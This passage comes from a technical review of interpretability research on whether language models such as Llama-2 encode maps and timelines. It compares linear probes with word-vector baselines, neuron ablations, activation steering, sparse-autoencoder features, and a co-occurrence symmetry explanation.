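To see what such a probe might use, Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to a place's GloVe vector correlates with the place's coordinates. The vectors of eastern places are closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and the vectors of western places are closer to those of American universities such as Purdue and Baylor. Southern places are closer to "dengue" and "mozambican". No single word has a correlation above 0.45, but a probe can combine many words.

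An R² of about 0.5 is therefore no evidence that a network has worked out anything about a place from its context. Even the vocabulary may matter less than it seems, because the spelling baseline in *How High Is 0.6?* scores slightly higher on both lists than the best word vectors. A probe can score fairly well using only spelling cues, such as whether a name looks French. The activations at layer 0 score about the same for coordinates, as an earlier section showed. Llama-2-7B's lead of about 0.3 over GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText still needs explaining.

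How much the comparison matters depends on what counts as the model's input. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes that a network has learned a world model only if no equally simple function of its input would produce the same world model. The paper gives geography as an example where a claim can easily fail this test, because word co-occurrence counts already contain a rough linear model of geography.

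When Llama-2 processes "Lyon", its input is only a token or two, so any information about which words occur near Lyon has to come from the weights, where training put it. The natural baseline for testing whether the model adds information to its input is therefore the spelling of the name, and Llama-2-7B clearly exceeds that baseline for world places. Word vectors instead help test whether the trained network holds more than a compressed record of which words occur together.

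### Vectors for identified places and people

Averaging word vectors gives every Washington County the same vector. Barenholtz therefore added a stronger baseline, Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector. It learns each vector from the words around links to the article and from the other articles it is linked with. Vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the historical figures, and the next table compares all representations on those items.

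| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, words averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

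The article vectors match Pythia-2.8B's R² on coordinates. On year of death, their R² is higher than Pythia-2.8B's and statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B's. Barenholtz concludes that much of the language models' advantage over word vectors comes from identifying which place or person a name refers to.

The baseline has a strong effect on how impressive Llama-2-7B looks. *How High Is 0.6?* recommends reporting the share of the available improvement that a probe achieves:

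share = (probe's R² − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the R² of a simple baseline, and the ceiling is the best R² achievable from the full input. The ceiling for names is unknown, but it can't exceed 1. With GloVe as the floor and 1 as the ceiling, Llama-2-7B achieves 78% of the possible improvement for coordinates and 61% for year of death. With the article vectors as the floor, these shares fall to 50% and about 10%.

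Pythia and the article vectors have similar R² for places, but Pythia's median error is less than half as large. Since R² depends on squared errors, Pythia must be closer for a typical place but make more very large mistakes. Llama-2-7B's median error for places is less than a third of the article vectors'. For dates the gap is small, and the article vectors do better than Pythia on both R² and median error.

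The article vectors also have unfair advantages over a language model. Barenholtz supplies the correct article for each item, while a language model has to infer from the name which entity is meant. The vectors were trained on the text and links of Wikipedia, which is also the source of the list of places. A town's article is usually linked with those of its region and country, which indicates its location more directly than ordinary text does. Barenholtz presents the vectors as proof that fixed associations can support most of the probe's performance once the entity is known, not as a fair competitor to a language model.

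### Order within countries and centuries

If the models only sort names into groups, they should be poor at ordering places within a country, and Barenholtz's main probe suggests that they are. As an earlier section showed, Llama-2-7B's predictions correlate only weakly with the true positions once country averages are subtracted, though GloVe's correlate even more weakly (0.06 for latitude and 0.05 for longitude). Within centuries, no language model exceeds 0.12 for year of death.

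Barenholtz then removed from the activations everything that a linear formula could predict from a place's country, which roughly amounts to subtracting each country's average activation. A new probe fitted to what was left had an R² of 0.01 or less, down from 0.88. R² would also collapse if the activations held a perfect map, so this result is not decisive. If one direction held the exact latitude of every town, removing the country averages would leave only how far each town lies north or south of its country's average. Those differences account for very little of the variation in latitude.

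The more informative result is that the new probe was better at ordering places within countries.

| Correlation within groups | Llama-2-7B, latitude / longitude | Llama-2-7B, year of death | Pythia-2.8B, latitude / longitude | Pythia-2.8B, year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Country or century removed | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.09 |
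| Structure shared with word vectors also removed | 0.46 / 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.00 |

The original probe has to get countries right because nearly all the squared error comes from them, and its mistakes about countries probably obscure the smaller differences within them. The activations therefore contain considerably more information about position within countries than the original probe recovered. This weakens Barenholtz's argument that the language models have little of the fine ordering a map should provide. Most of that ordering also remains after removing what the activations share with word vectors.

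The model may still be sorting places into groups smaller than countries. Large countries dominate the correlation because they have the largest internal distances, so a model that recognizes American states and Canadian provinces could score well without a map. Repeating the procedure with states and provinces as the groups would test this. The results for historical figures give much less support for a detailed timeline. The correlation within centuries stays near 0.1, and almost all of it disappears when the structure shared with word vectors is removed.

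### Leaving out whole continents and periods

When a country is left out, its neighbors are still in the training data, so Barenholtz left out entire continents. With each of five continents left out in turn, Llama-2-7B's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both when the same places were split at random. Pythia and the word vectors did worse than Llama. The article vectors did better than Llama on latitude (−0.03) and slightly worse on longitude (−0.68).

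A negative score is weaker evidence of failure here than usual, because even a constant guess would score below zero. Europe, for example, lies well north of most other places on the list, so guessing the average of the other four continents would put it too far south. The same problem affects any continent whose average location differs from that of the others. But the errors are still huge. With the Americas held out, Llama-2-7B's median longitude error was 152 degrees, enough to move Chicago east to the longitude of Afghanistan.

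For the timeline, Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods of about equal size and left out one period at a time. The table gives median errors in years.

| Period left out | GloVe | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths up to 1150 | 644 | 509 |
| 1151–1385 | 174 | 133 |
| 1386–1599 | 156 | 108 |
| 1600–1814 | 183 | 97 |
| Deaths from 1815 | 398 | 337 |
| None (random split) | 174 | 101 |

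For the three middle periods, both probes do about as well as they do on a random split. They can date people from a gap in the training data, but they fail beyond the earliest or latest training dates. Llama-2-7B is more accurate in every row, but it fails on the same periods as GloVe. One would expect this if both rely on vocabulary that changes gradually, so that a person from 1500 resembles people from 1350 and 1650.

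These results don't prove that the models lack a map. A probe trained without the Americas cannot have learned how the activations of American places relate to longitude, and it may rely on clues, such as language, that point to the wrong locations there. The failure does show that the usual random split is an easy test, because success requires only that each new name resemble the names of some nearby places in the training data.

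The largest model in Barenholtz's study is Llama-2-7B, so the results may not apply to larger ones. No one has run these controls on Llama-2-70B or on any recent frontier model. The study also leaves out the artworks, where the evidence for the language models may be strongest, because spelling predicts release dates poorly, probe accuracy rises a good deal with model size, and leaving a decade out of the probe's training data lowers accuracy only a little. Word vectors might also predict these dates well, because the names include the artist or author.

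### An axis through a few examples

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, did without a trained probe. They used commercial embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector and which outsiders can use without access to the layers inside. To build an axis for time, they took a few pairs of texts, one late and one early, and added up the differences between their vectors:

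d = Σ (late text − early text)

The score of any other text is the cosine similarity between its vector and d. The only supervision is the choice of examples, so this method can memorize far less than a probe with thousands of fitted weights.

Using three pairs of State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, they compared the order of the scores with the chronological order of the speeches. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the number of pairs of speeches in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It was 0.79 for one model and 0.59 for another. For well-known places, the scores from two pairs of examples had correlations of 0.80 with latitude and 0.94 with longitude. They had picked some of these places as extreme points for the axes, and their list was much more selective than Gurnee and Tegmark's.

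These results make it hard to argue that geography and chronology exist only in the probe. But they don't show whether the model has a map or only word associations, because one can draw the same kind of axis through word vectors. On several years of daily news, Feuerstein and colleagues' axes ordered dates between the examples well but failed on dates outside them, as the probes did on historical figures. They attribute the signal to gradual changes in what the news is about, and doubt that it reflects a universal sense of time. In preliminary tests, the signal persisted after they masked years, events and people's names.

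They also looked for the circular longitude that Davis found missing. They used separate axes from Manhattan to Budapest, Budapest to Tokyo, and Tokyo back to Manhattan. The ordering was best (a τ of 0.85) on the last axis, which crosses the 180° line, and they suggest that the model may represent longitude as a circle. But each text included the country, as in "Manhattan, United States", so a model could order many of the cities correctly just by distinguishing American cities from Asian ones. A stricter test would be to train a probe on Llama-2's activations to predict Konkol and colleagues' three coordinates, leaving the islands near the 180° line out of the training data, and then check whether the probe places those islands in the Pacific.

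## Individual neurons that track place or time, and tests of whether they matter

A probe learns its weights from labeled examples, so some of the map it produces may come from the fitting. A neuron's weights come only from the model's training on text, so Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons that behave like their probes and tested whether interfering with a few of them changes the model's predictions. They call the existence of such neurons very strong evidence that the model has learned features for space and time and uses them.

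### Matching neurons to a probe

A neuron's input weights, its output weights and a latitude probe's weights are all vectors with the same dimension as the residual stream, so they can be compared directly using cosine similarity. If the similarity is high, the neuron reads from, or writes to, nearly the same direction the probe reads from.

Llama-2-7B has about 352,000 neurons, so a few weak matches will occur by chance. But two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Their cosine similarity is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, and the highest among a million random pairs would usually be below 0.1.

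Gurnee and Tegmark then used the weights of the best-matching neurons as probes, projecting the saved activations onto each neuron's weights to get one number per name. These numbers follow the true locations or dates quite closely. For neuron 3610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B (L19.3610), the correlation with the release dates of artworks is 0.77. The neurons are sensitive to every type of entity on the lists, which is further evidence against separate directions for different types, such as cities and lakes.

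The neuron's activation may follow the date less closely than such a projection does, because a Llama-2 neuron multiplies two numbers together.

The model learned its weights without coordinates, but the labels still played an indirect part because Gurnee and Tegmark used a supervised probe to select neurons. Their search shows that some neurons correlate with location or date, but not that many do. It also doesn't settle the dispute over whether models represent maps or only groups of places, because a neuron that only separates Europe from other continents would also correlate with latitude.

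### Why a single neuron gives a lower bound

Gurnee and Tegmark treat a probe's performance as an approximate upper bound on how well a model represents location, since the probe is trained on the correct answers and can combine every entry of the activation. The bound is approximate because a probe fitted differently may find more, as Barenholtz's did for positions within countries. A single neuron's performance gives a lower bound, because the model probably spreads its representation of location over many neurons.

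They expect this spreading because of superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons or entries in its activations. It can do so by giving the features directions that are almost, but not exactly, at right angles. Suppose that an activation x is a sum of features with directions fᵢ, each of length 1, and strengths aᵢ. Reading off feature 1 gives

f₁ · x = a₁ + Σ aᵢ (f₁ · fᵢ)

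where the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is interference. If the directions are random, the activation has 4,096 entries and 100 other features are active at strength 1, the interference is typically about 10 × 0.016 = 0.16. That is small compared with a₁ = 1. With 4,000 features active at once it would be about as large as the signal, so superposition only works if few features are active at a time.

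Neurons in such a network are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A neuron with a single meaning is called monosemantic. Gurnee's doctoral thesis, *Towards an Artificial Neuroscience* (2025), which includes the work on space and time, reports both kinds in full-scale language models.

The thesis also compared models trained from different random starting weights and found that 1 to 5% of neurons are "universal", meaning they have close counterparts in the other models. If space and time neurons belong to this group, they are a regular product of training rather than an accident of one model. Earlier work that Gurnee and Tegmark cite found "region" neurons in a model trained on images and text, which is a hint that such neurons do arise regularly.

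### Holding a time neuron at a fixed value

To test whether L19.3610 affects the output, Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2-7B the title and creator of a famous song, film or book, followed by "was written in 19". The next token should be the digit for the decade. They fixed the neuron's activation at the same value on every token, repeated this for a range of values, and tracked the probabilities of the top five next tokens. In all three cases, changing this activation alone changed the predicted decade. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on neurons 0 to 8 of the same layer.

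The input stayed the same throughout, so the neuron must have caused the change. It is less certain that the neuron represents time, because a neuron that promotes larger digits in general would also move a song from the 1960s to the 1980s. Running the same test on a price or a house number would distinguish these two possibilities, and work on other numeric properties, described below, gives some reason to do so. The test also used only three titles, and it held the neuron at one value on every token, which would never happen when a model reads ordinary text.

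### Switching neurons off

Gurnee and Tegmark also set single neurons to zero while Llama-2-7B processed Wikipedia articles about places and recent entertainment. They recorded how much this raised the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. If the loss rises by 2.1, that probability falls to about an eighth of what it was. For each of four neurons, they list the ten contexts where the loss rose most.

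| Neuron | Increase in loss | Correct next tokens in the ten contexts |
|---|---|---|
| L20.7573 (space) | 1.76–2.11 | seven codes for tropical climates, two digits of temperatures, "March" |
| L20.7423 (space) | 1.07–1.97 | "Europe" five times, "Western", "Southern", "I", two digits of years |
| L18.9387 (time) | 1.25–2.25 | nine openings of song or album titles, one initial in a name |
| L19.3610 (time) | 0.81–1.08 | seven parts of titles, two digits of years, the start of a name |

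The results for the space neurons make sense geographically. Without L20.7573, the model has trouble predicting, for example, the code for a tropical monsoon climate in a sentence about Goroka, a town in Papua New Guinea. Without L20.7423, it is less likely to say that Mount Etna is one of the tallest active volcanoes in "Europe". But the first neuron may simply respond to tropical climates and the second to Europe, in which case their activations would correlate with coordinates without encoding them.

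The time neurons are harder to interpret. Seven of the contexts for L18.9387 mention a year from 1991 to 1993, so this neuron may help the model choose among songs of that period. Only two of the ten worst-affected contexts for L19.3610, the neuron that moved the predicted decade, involve writing a date. The others include an ABBA album from the 1970s and a single from 2016. L19.3610 may help the model recall titles by narrowing down the period, or it may have a second role in recalling titles that is unrelated to dates.

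The ten contexts where the loss rose most are also weak evidence of the neuron's overall effect, because every neuron has ten such contexts and the list doesn't show how much the loss rose elsewhere. Wu and colleagues made a simple version of the fuller comparison, for language instead of place. They switched off the neurons most selective for Chinese in Llama-3.1-8B and measured the loss on one Chinese sentence and one English sentence. The loss rose by an average of 10.7 per token in Chinese and only 0.5 in English. A similar test for a space neuron would compare the rise in loss for tropical places with the rise for places elsewhere, and the rise for facts about climate with the rise for other facts about the same places.

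If silencing units has only a small effect, that may be only because the model also holds the information elsewhere. In *From Text to Space* (2025), a model moved an agent around a small grid described in text. Silencing 286 units whose activity tracked whether a move was correct lowered the success rate only from 59% to 55%. The paper concludes that spatial information is widely distributed, although these units did not track the agent's position.

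### Building the feature or reading it

All four of Gurnee and Tegmark's neurons are in layers 18 to 20 of 32, at roughly 60% depth. Probe accuracy has already levelled off by then, so these neurons probably aren't the main source of the location or date information. They seem more likely to use it to predict something else, such as a climate code.

Gurnee and Tegmark's search method may also have favored these layers. Directions shift somewhat from layer to layer, so a probe fitted at 60% depth will mostly match neurons near that depth. Neurons that build the feature in earlier layers may not resemble a latitude probe at all. For example, a probe can estimate latitude from the combined output of one neuron that adds "in Italy" and another that adds "coastal town", even if neither points along latitude.

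A neuron can also both read an existing feature and add to it. Finding the neurons that build the feature would require switching off neurons in layers 1 to 16 and measuring how much the accuracy of a probe on a later layer falls. Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments measured changes in next-token prediction, which cannot distinguish neurons that build the feature from neurons that read it.

### Neurons that prefer years to numbers

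Li and colleagues took a different approach in *The Other Mind*. They gave ten open models every value from 1525 to 2524, labeled once as "Year" and once as "Number", and recorded the activations of all MLP neurons at the last token. They called a neuron "temporal-preferential" if it met three conditions:

- Its average activation was higher for years, by more than two standard deviations (a Cohen's d above 2).
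- The difference was statistically significant, with p below 0.0001 after a correction for testing many neurons.
- It was more active for the year than for the number at more than 95% of the values.

These neurons typically make up between 0.67% and 1.71% of the total, and most are in the middle and late layers.

A neuron can meet all three conditions without encoding a date. The table applies them to four invented neurons.

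| Activation after "Year" | Activation after "Number" | Cohen's d | Values with a preference for years | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 for every year (standard deviation 0.5) | About 0 (standard deviation 0.5) | 10 | 100% | yes |
| Rises evenly from 0 to 10 | 0 | 2.4 | nearly 100% | yes |
| 10 from 1901 to 2000, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 10% | no |
| Rises evenly from 0 to 10 | Rises evenly from 0 to 10 | 0 | 0% | no |

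The neuron in the top row detects only that the text is about a year, yet it gets by far the highest score. The neuron for the twentieth century carries information about dates but fails. Cohen's d divides the difference in averages by the standard deviation across years, so variation from one year to the next lowers a neuron's score.

Whether the selected neurons also encode dates is therefore a separate question. Li and colleagues took the 1,000 neurons with the strongest preference in each model and plotted their average activation for each year. In several models, this average is lowest at a particular year and rises on both sides. They also fitted the following curve to the selected neurons in each layer, using 2025 as the present and treating past and future separately:

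activation = α log |2025 − year| + β

The fit generally improves with model size. The best result from any single layer of Qwen2.5-72B comes from layer 71, near the end of the network, where the curve explains 76% of the variation for past years.

The neurons' activity varies with the year in a way that matches the similarity ratings from the same models. But an average over many neurons may look smooth even if few of them follow the curve individually. Familiarity could also explain the shape, since recent years appear in text far more often than distant ones. Li and colleagues think the training text contributes, and they found that years in the distant past and future cluster together in separate embedding models. They didn't switch the neurons off, so there is no evidence yet that the ratings depend on them.

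### Pushing cities toward their true coordinates

If superposition spreads location over many neurons, changing one neuron moves only a small part of the feature. Researchers can instead change the activation along the direction that a probe has found. Within months of Gurnee and Tegmark's paper, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) did this in *More than Correlation* to test whether models use their spatial representations. They worked with DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, which have 1.5 and 1.3 billion parameters.

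They trained probes to predict the coordinates of cities. They then adjusted a city's activation h in small steps, each of which reduced the probe's error L for the city's true location:

h ← h − ∂L/∂h

In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier on GPT-Neo's last layer to name each city's country. Its accuracy rose when they moved the activations in an earlier layer toward the true locations and fell when they moved them away, while random changes had no effect. When they moved Tokyo's activations toward Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but the classifier's answer did not change.

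This shows that later layers carry the change forward in a form related to countries. But the researchers added the classifier, which is much like a second probe, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-Neo itself uses the information. Each step toward the true location also gives the model part of the answer.

Chen and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on the model's own predictions. They gave the model sentences of the form "[city] is located in the country of" and adjusted the activation at the city's last token in layer 12, using 80 steps in either direction.

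| Measure | Toward the true location | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct country ranked first | +0.2 points | −49.6 points |
| Correct country in the top five | +0.35 points | −69.8 points |
| Score (logit) of the correct country | +0.01 | −9.25 |

Moving the coordinates away from the true location reduced accuracy by 49.6 points, to nearly zero, so the model must have started at only about 50%. Better coordinates corrected almost none of its many wrong answers. This is evidence against the paper's suggestion that the improvement was tiny because the model was already close to its best.

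The large losses are weaker evidence than they seem. With a linear probe and squared error, each step toward the truth multiplies the probe's error by a constant slightly below 1, and each step away multiplies it by a constant slightly above 1. If the constants are 0.95 and 1.05, then after 80 steps an error of 4 degrees of latitude shrinks to less than 0.1 degrees in one direction and grows to about 200 degrees in the other. An error of 200 degrees puts the probe's estimate outside the range of possible latitudes, and an activation that far from normal could ruin the prediction whatever the direction represents. Moving the activation the same distance in a random direction would test this. Chen and colleagues report a random comparison for the country classifier but not for next-word prediction.

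### Steering a birth year

*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) gives better evidence that a model's answers depend on such directions, because its changes to activations stayed within the range that occurs naturally. Heinzerling and Inui asked Llama-2 models questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and recorded both the activation at the end of the name and the model's answer. They then used partial least squares, a regression method that looks for a few directions that vary with the answer. In Llama-2-13B, seven directions predicted the stated birth year with an R² of 0.91.

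Next, they added varying amounts of one direction at a time to the activations of the name and its neighboring tokens, in five layers centered at 30% depth. The model normally gives Popper's correct birth year, 1902. Along one direction, the answer rose from 1880 at the lowest amount to 1929, 1964 and finally 2012 at the highest. Other directions had less consistent effects. Along the one most closely associated with birth years, increasingly negative amounts moved the answer back to 1619 and then forward to 1888.

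For 100 people not used in the fit, the correlation between the setting and the stated birth year averaged 0.84. This correlation measures only whether the answers change in the right order. For population, the average was 0.65, and the answers could be absurd. At high settings, the model gave the small German town of Zittau 7.5 billion inhabitants. The average for longitude was 0.55, so the evidence that the model uses such a direction is weaker for place than for time.

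The changes also affected answers to other questions. Adding a birth-year direction shifted stated death years, with a correlation of 0.68. That might be reasonable, since someone born later should die later, but side effects appeared across all the properties tested, as these average correlations show.

| Model | Property targeted | Other properties |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.85 | 0.58 |

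Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the smaller model uses much the same directions for any quantity, from small to large, and that the larger model also has more specific ones. Their suspicion matters for L19.3610, which is in the smaller model, and it fits the tense experiments, where early layers treated a year much like any other number of its size.

Edits made 30% of the way through the network show that the activation at the name already influences the date the model will state, even though probe accuracy for historical figures is still rising at that depth. Later layers don't have to finish refining the date before the model can use it.

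### Sparse features for places

A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo superposition by rebuilding an activation from a few features. The transcoders that revealed features representing years work similarly, but they rebuild an MLP's output instead.

De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2026), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, applied one to place names. They gave Mistral-7B the names of 20,343 places in the United Kingdom, Italy and four American states, and averaged the activations over each name's tokens. They did not use a probe. Instead, they measured whether nearby places have similar values with Moran's I, a standard statistic in geography:

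I = (N ÷ Σ wᵢⱼ) × Σ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) ÷ Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here xᵢ is the value for place i, x̄ is the average over all N places, and the weight wᵢⱼ is positive only if places i and j are neighbors. I is close to 0 if the values are scattered at random and positive if neighbors have similar values.

Of the 12,288 activation entries across three layers, 1,841 (15%) had a significant I of at least 0.3. De Sabbata and colleagues call these entries neurons, but they come from the input to the MLP, so they aren't neurons in the sense used here. Most seem to be polysemantic. For example, one has high values for both New York State and Northern Ireland, and its values also increase from northern to southern Italy.

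Part of this pattern comes from the prompts, which gave the country for each British place, the province for each Italian one and the state for each American one, as in "Cardiff, Wales". Because the activations are averaged over tokens, the word "Wales" contributes to the activation of every Welsh town, so neighboring towns would have similar activations even if the model had learned nothing about them. The change from north to south in Italy is better evidence, because the prompts named provinces but didn't mention the north or the south.

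The sparse autoencoder, trained on one middle layer, produced some clearer features. One is active across southern Italy and almost nowhere else. Another is active for large cities, including London, Milan and Philadelphia. Other features still mix places, such as one for both northeastern Italy and northwestern England.

Of the autoencoder's 32,768 features, 99.5% were never active for any of the names. About 155 were active, and 67 of those, more than 40%, had a clear spatial pattern. De Sabbata and colleagues instead compare the 67 with all 32,768 features, which gives 0.2%, and take this as a sign that Mistral stores geographic information in a sparse and diffuse way. But the percentage is low mostly because the autoencoder had far more features than the data required. The study didn't switch any features off, so it doesn't show that Mistral uses them.

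The southern Italy feature fits the view that models sort places into regions, including regions larger than those in the prompt. It also fits Gurnee and Tegmark's conjecture of a mesh of reference points, which they proposed to look for with sparse autoencoders. To confirm the mesh, researchers would need to find features at several levels, such as region, province and town, and show that the model combines them to place a town between two reference points.

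### Distances and positions stated in the text

Davis objected that the model might not use the probe's map to work out distances. De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 2 2B processes distances, using 249 British towns and cities, in *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*. They gave the model sentences saying that a place lies "near the city of" or, for instance, "two hundred miles from the city of", and copied MLP outputs from the "near" version into the other. Copying had the strongest effect in the first layers, at the end of the number. This suggests that early MLPs matter for processing the stated distance. Davis's question remains open because the experiment measured how closely the model's predictions resembled those for "near", not whether the predicted city was two hundred miles away.

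Models may use different features for positions described in a text than for real places. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on invented layouts, turns and sequences of movements, and found that only 12 to 18% of the sparse features overlapped between types of task. Removing the main spatial features reduced accuracy by 14.5% on sequences of movements, while removing other features had a negligible effect. They also report a 29% reduction for tracking which way someone faces, but this is hard to interpret because the intact model scored only 23 to 28%, close to chance. None of these tasks involved real places, so a neuron or feature that tracks latitude may play no part in them.

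## Why word statistics can produce decodable coordinates

Probes and interventions show that language models hold information about places and dates, but they don't explain why training on text should arrange that information so that a weighted sum gives a latitude or a year. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that starts from how often pairs of words appear near each other. They posted the paper in February 2026 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML.

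Karkada and colleagues argue that the closer two places or two years are, the more often texts mention them together. If how often they appear together depends only on distance, the word vectors that a model learns from these counts vary in waves across the map or the timeline, and a linear probe can combine these waves to recover a coordinate. They prove this for word vectors like those of Word2Vec and test experimentally how far it holds for language models.

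### Counting which words appear together

Raw counts are a poor measure of association, because a word like "the" appears near everything. Karkada and colleagues therefore compare how often two words appear near each other with how often they would if each word appeared independently:

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) ÷ ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

P(i) is word i's share of the text, and P(i, j) is the share of nearby word pairs that consist of i and j. "Nearby" means up to 16 words apart, and closer pairs get more weight. The values of M for all pairs form the normalized co-occurrence matrix, a table with one row and one column for every word.

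Suppose that chance alone would put "Oslo" near "Bergen" 10 times in some text. If the two words actually appear near each other 30 times, M is (30 − 10) ÷ 20 = 1. If they do so 10 times, M is 0, and if they never do, M is −2, the lowest possible value. M is usually close to the logarithm of the ratio of the observed count to the expected count, which is about 1.1 in the first case. That logarithm is an older measure called pointwise mutual information, but it becomes minus infinity for words that never appear near each other.

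### What word vectors keep

The Wikipedia text in these experiments has a vocabulary of 25,000 words, so M has 625 million entries. A word vector model has to summarize them with perhaps a few hundred numbers per word. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out which summary it learns. They replaced Word2Vec's training objective with a close approximation and showed that, with suitable weights for the word pairs, training then minimizes

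‖WWᵀ − M‖²

Each row of W is one word's vector. Each entry of WWᵀ is the dot product of two word vectors, so training moves that dot product toward the association between the two words.

Short vectors can't match every entry, and the best compromise comes from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector φ is a list with one value per word that M merely rescales when it multiplies the list. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue λ. Adding up all the eigenvectors in the right proportions rebuilds the whole matrix:

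M = λ₁φ₁φ₁ᵀ + λ₂φ₂φ₂ᵀ + λ₃φ₃φ₃ᵀ + …

With d numbers per word, the best vectors keep the d terms with the largest eigenvalues, because dropping the smallest loses the least. The vector for word i is then (√λ₁ φ₁(i), √λ₂ φ₂(i), …). Training also fits the terms roughly one at a time, starting with the largest eigenvalue. The approximation changes little in practice, since vectors trained this way on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia closely resembled Word2Vec's, both during training and on standard tests.

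Predicting the arrangement of the months or years therefore requires the leading eigenvectors of their part of the matrix. This is strictly true only if the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce M in full, an assumption that becomes important below.

### The symmetry assumption

Karkada and colleagues assume that the ratio of observed to expected co-occurrence for two places or two dates depends only on the distance between them. The years 1810 and 1820 should then appear together more often than chance by the same factor as 1950 and 1960. They call this translation symmetry because shifting both years by the same amount leaves the ratio unchanged.

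The Wikipedia counts support the assumption for time. Karkada and colleagues averaged M over all pairs of months separated by the same interval, and the averages fell nearly exponentially as the interval grew. The data for years also followed an exponential curve once the researchers added a constant.

They did not check the counts for places this directly, but an older result is relevant. Louwerse and Zwaan worried that their maps of American cities might reflect the newspaper convention of opening articles with the name of a city and its state. They therefore repeated the study with a trillion-word collection of web text, counting how often each pair of the 50 cities appeared within four or five words of each other. The resulting arrangement still correlated with longitude (0.36) and latitude (0.32). Distance clearly affects which cities people mention together, but with correlations this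 low, many other factors could too.

Borders probably also affect how often two places are mentioned together, so the assumption that co-occurrence depends only on distance is at best a rough approximation for geography. Strasbourg lies just across the Rhine from the German town of Kehl and about 400 km from Paris, yet French texts presumably mention it with Paris far more often than with Kehl.

### From distances to waves

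The months are the easiest case because the year wraps around. Place them on a circle, 30 degrees apart, and give the month at angle θ the value cos θ. Multiplying this list by M replaces each month's value with a weighted sum of all twelve values, in which the weights depend only on distance. Two months that lie an angle δ to either side get the same weight, and their values add up to

cos(θ + δ) + cos(θ − δ) = 2 cos δ × cos θ

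This is the month's original value multiplied by 2 cos δ, which is the same for every month. Since this holds for every δ, the weighted sum is the original wave multiplied by a constant. The cosine wave is therefore an eigenvector of M, as are the matching sine wave and the waves that complete two, three or more cycles a year.

The eigenvalues determine which waves matter most. In an invented example, M is 1 for a month paired with itself and halves with each month of distance, down to 1/64 for months half a year apart.

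| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.33 |

The slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, so they are the leading components. Neighboring months carry the most weight, and in a slow wave they have similar values and reinforce each other, while in a fast wave they have opposite signs and partly cancel. In general, when association declines exponentially with distance, the eigenvalue of a wave with frequency k is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 + σ²k²), where σ measures how far the association reaches.

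The two largest components are a cosine and a sine that each complete one cycle per year, so plotting one against the other puts the months on a circle. The faster waves bend this circle into further dimensions. Researchers had already noticed these bends in language models and called them "ripples".

Historical years don't wrap around, so their waves have to fit a line with two ends. The components are still sines and cosines, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. For the years 1700 to 2020, if the association between two years falls to 37% of its value with every 160 years between them, the paper's formulas give a first component that rises from the early eighteenth century until 1984 and then falls slightly. This component has the same value in 2020 as in 1948, but the second component, a cosine, has different values in those two years. Plotted against each other, the two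 components form an open curve shaped like a horseshoe.

On a map, the waves can run north to south, east to west or diagonally. Real places are not evenly spaced, so their components have no exact formula. A computer can still calculate them for any assumed decline with distance, and the slow waves again come first.

### Adding the waves up

None of these components is a latitude or a year, since a wave goes up and down while a coordinate only increases. But a sum of waves can come close to a straight line. For a position x between −1 and 1,

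x = (2/π) × (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

A linear probe computes this kind of sum, with the fractions as its weights. For the year 1975 on a timeline from 1900 to 2000, x is 0.5, and the estimate swings around the true date and gradually settles on it.

| Fastest sine wave included | Estimated year |
|---|---|
| 1st | 1982 |
| 3rd | 1971 |
| 5th | 1978 |
| 7th | 1973 |
| 9th | 1977 |

The even-numbered waves are zero at this position, so they don't change the estimate. The cosines don't help estimate any year, because they have the same value at equal distances before and after 1950.

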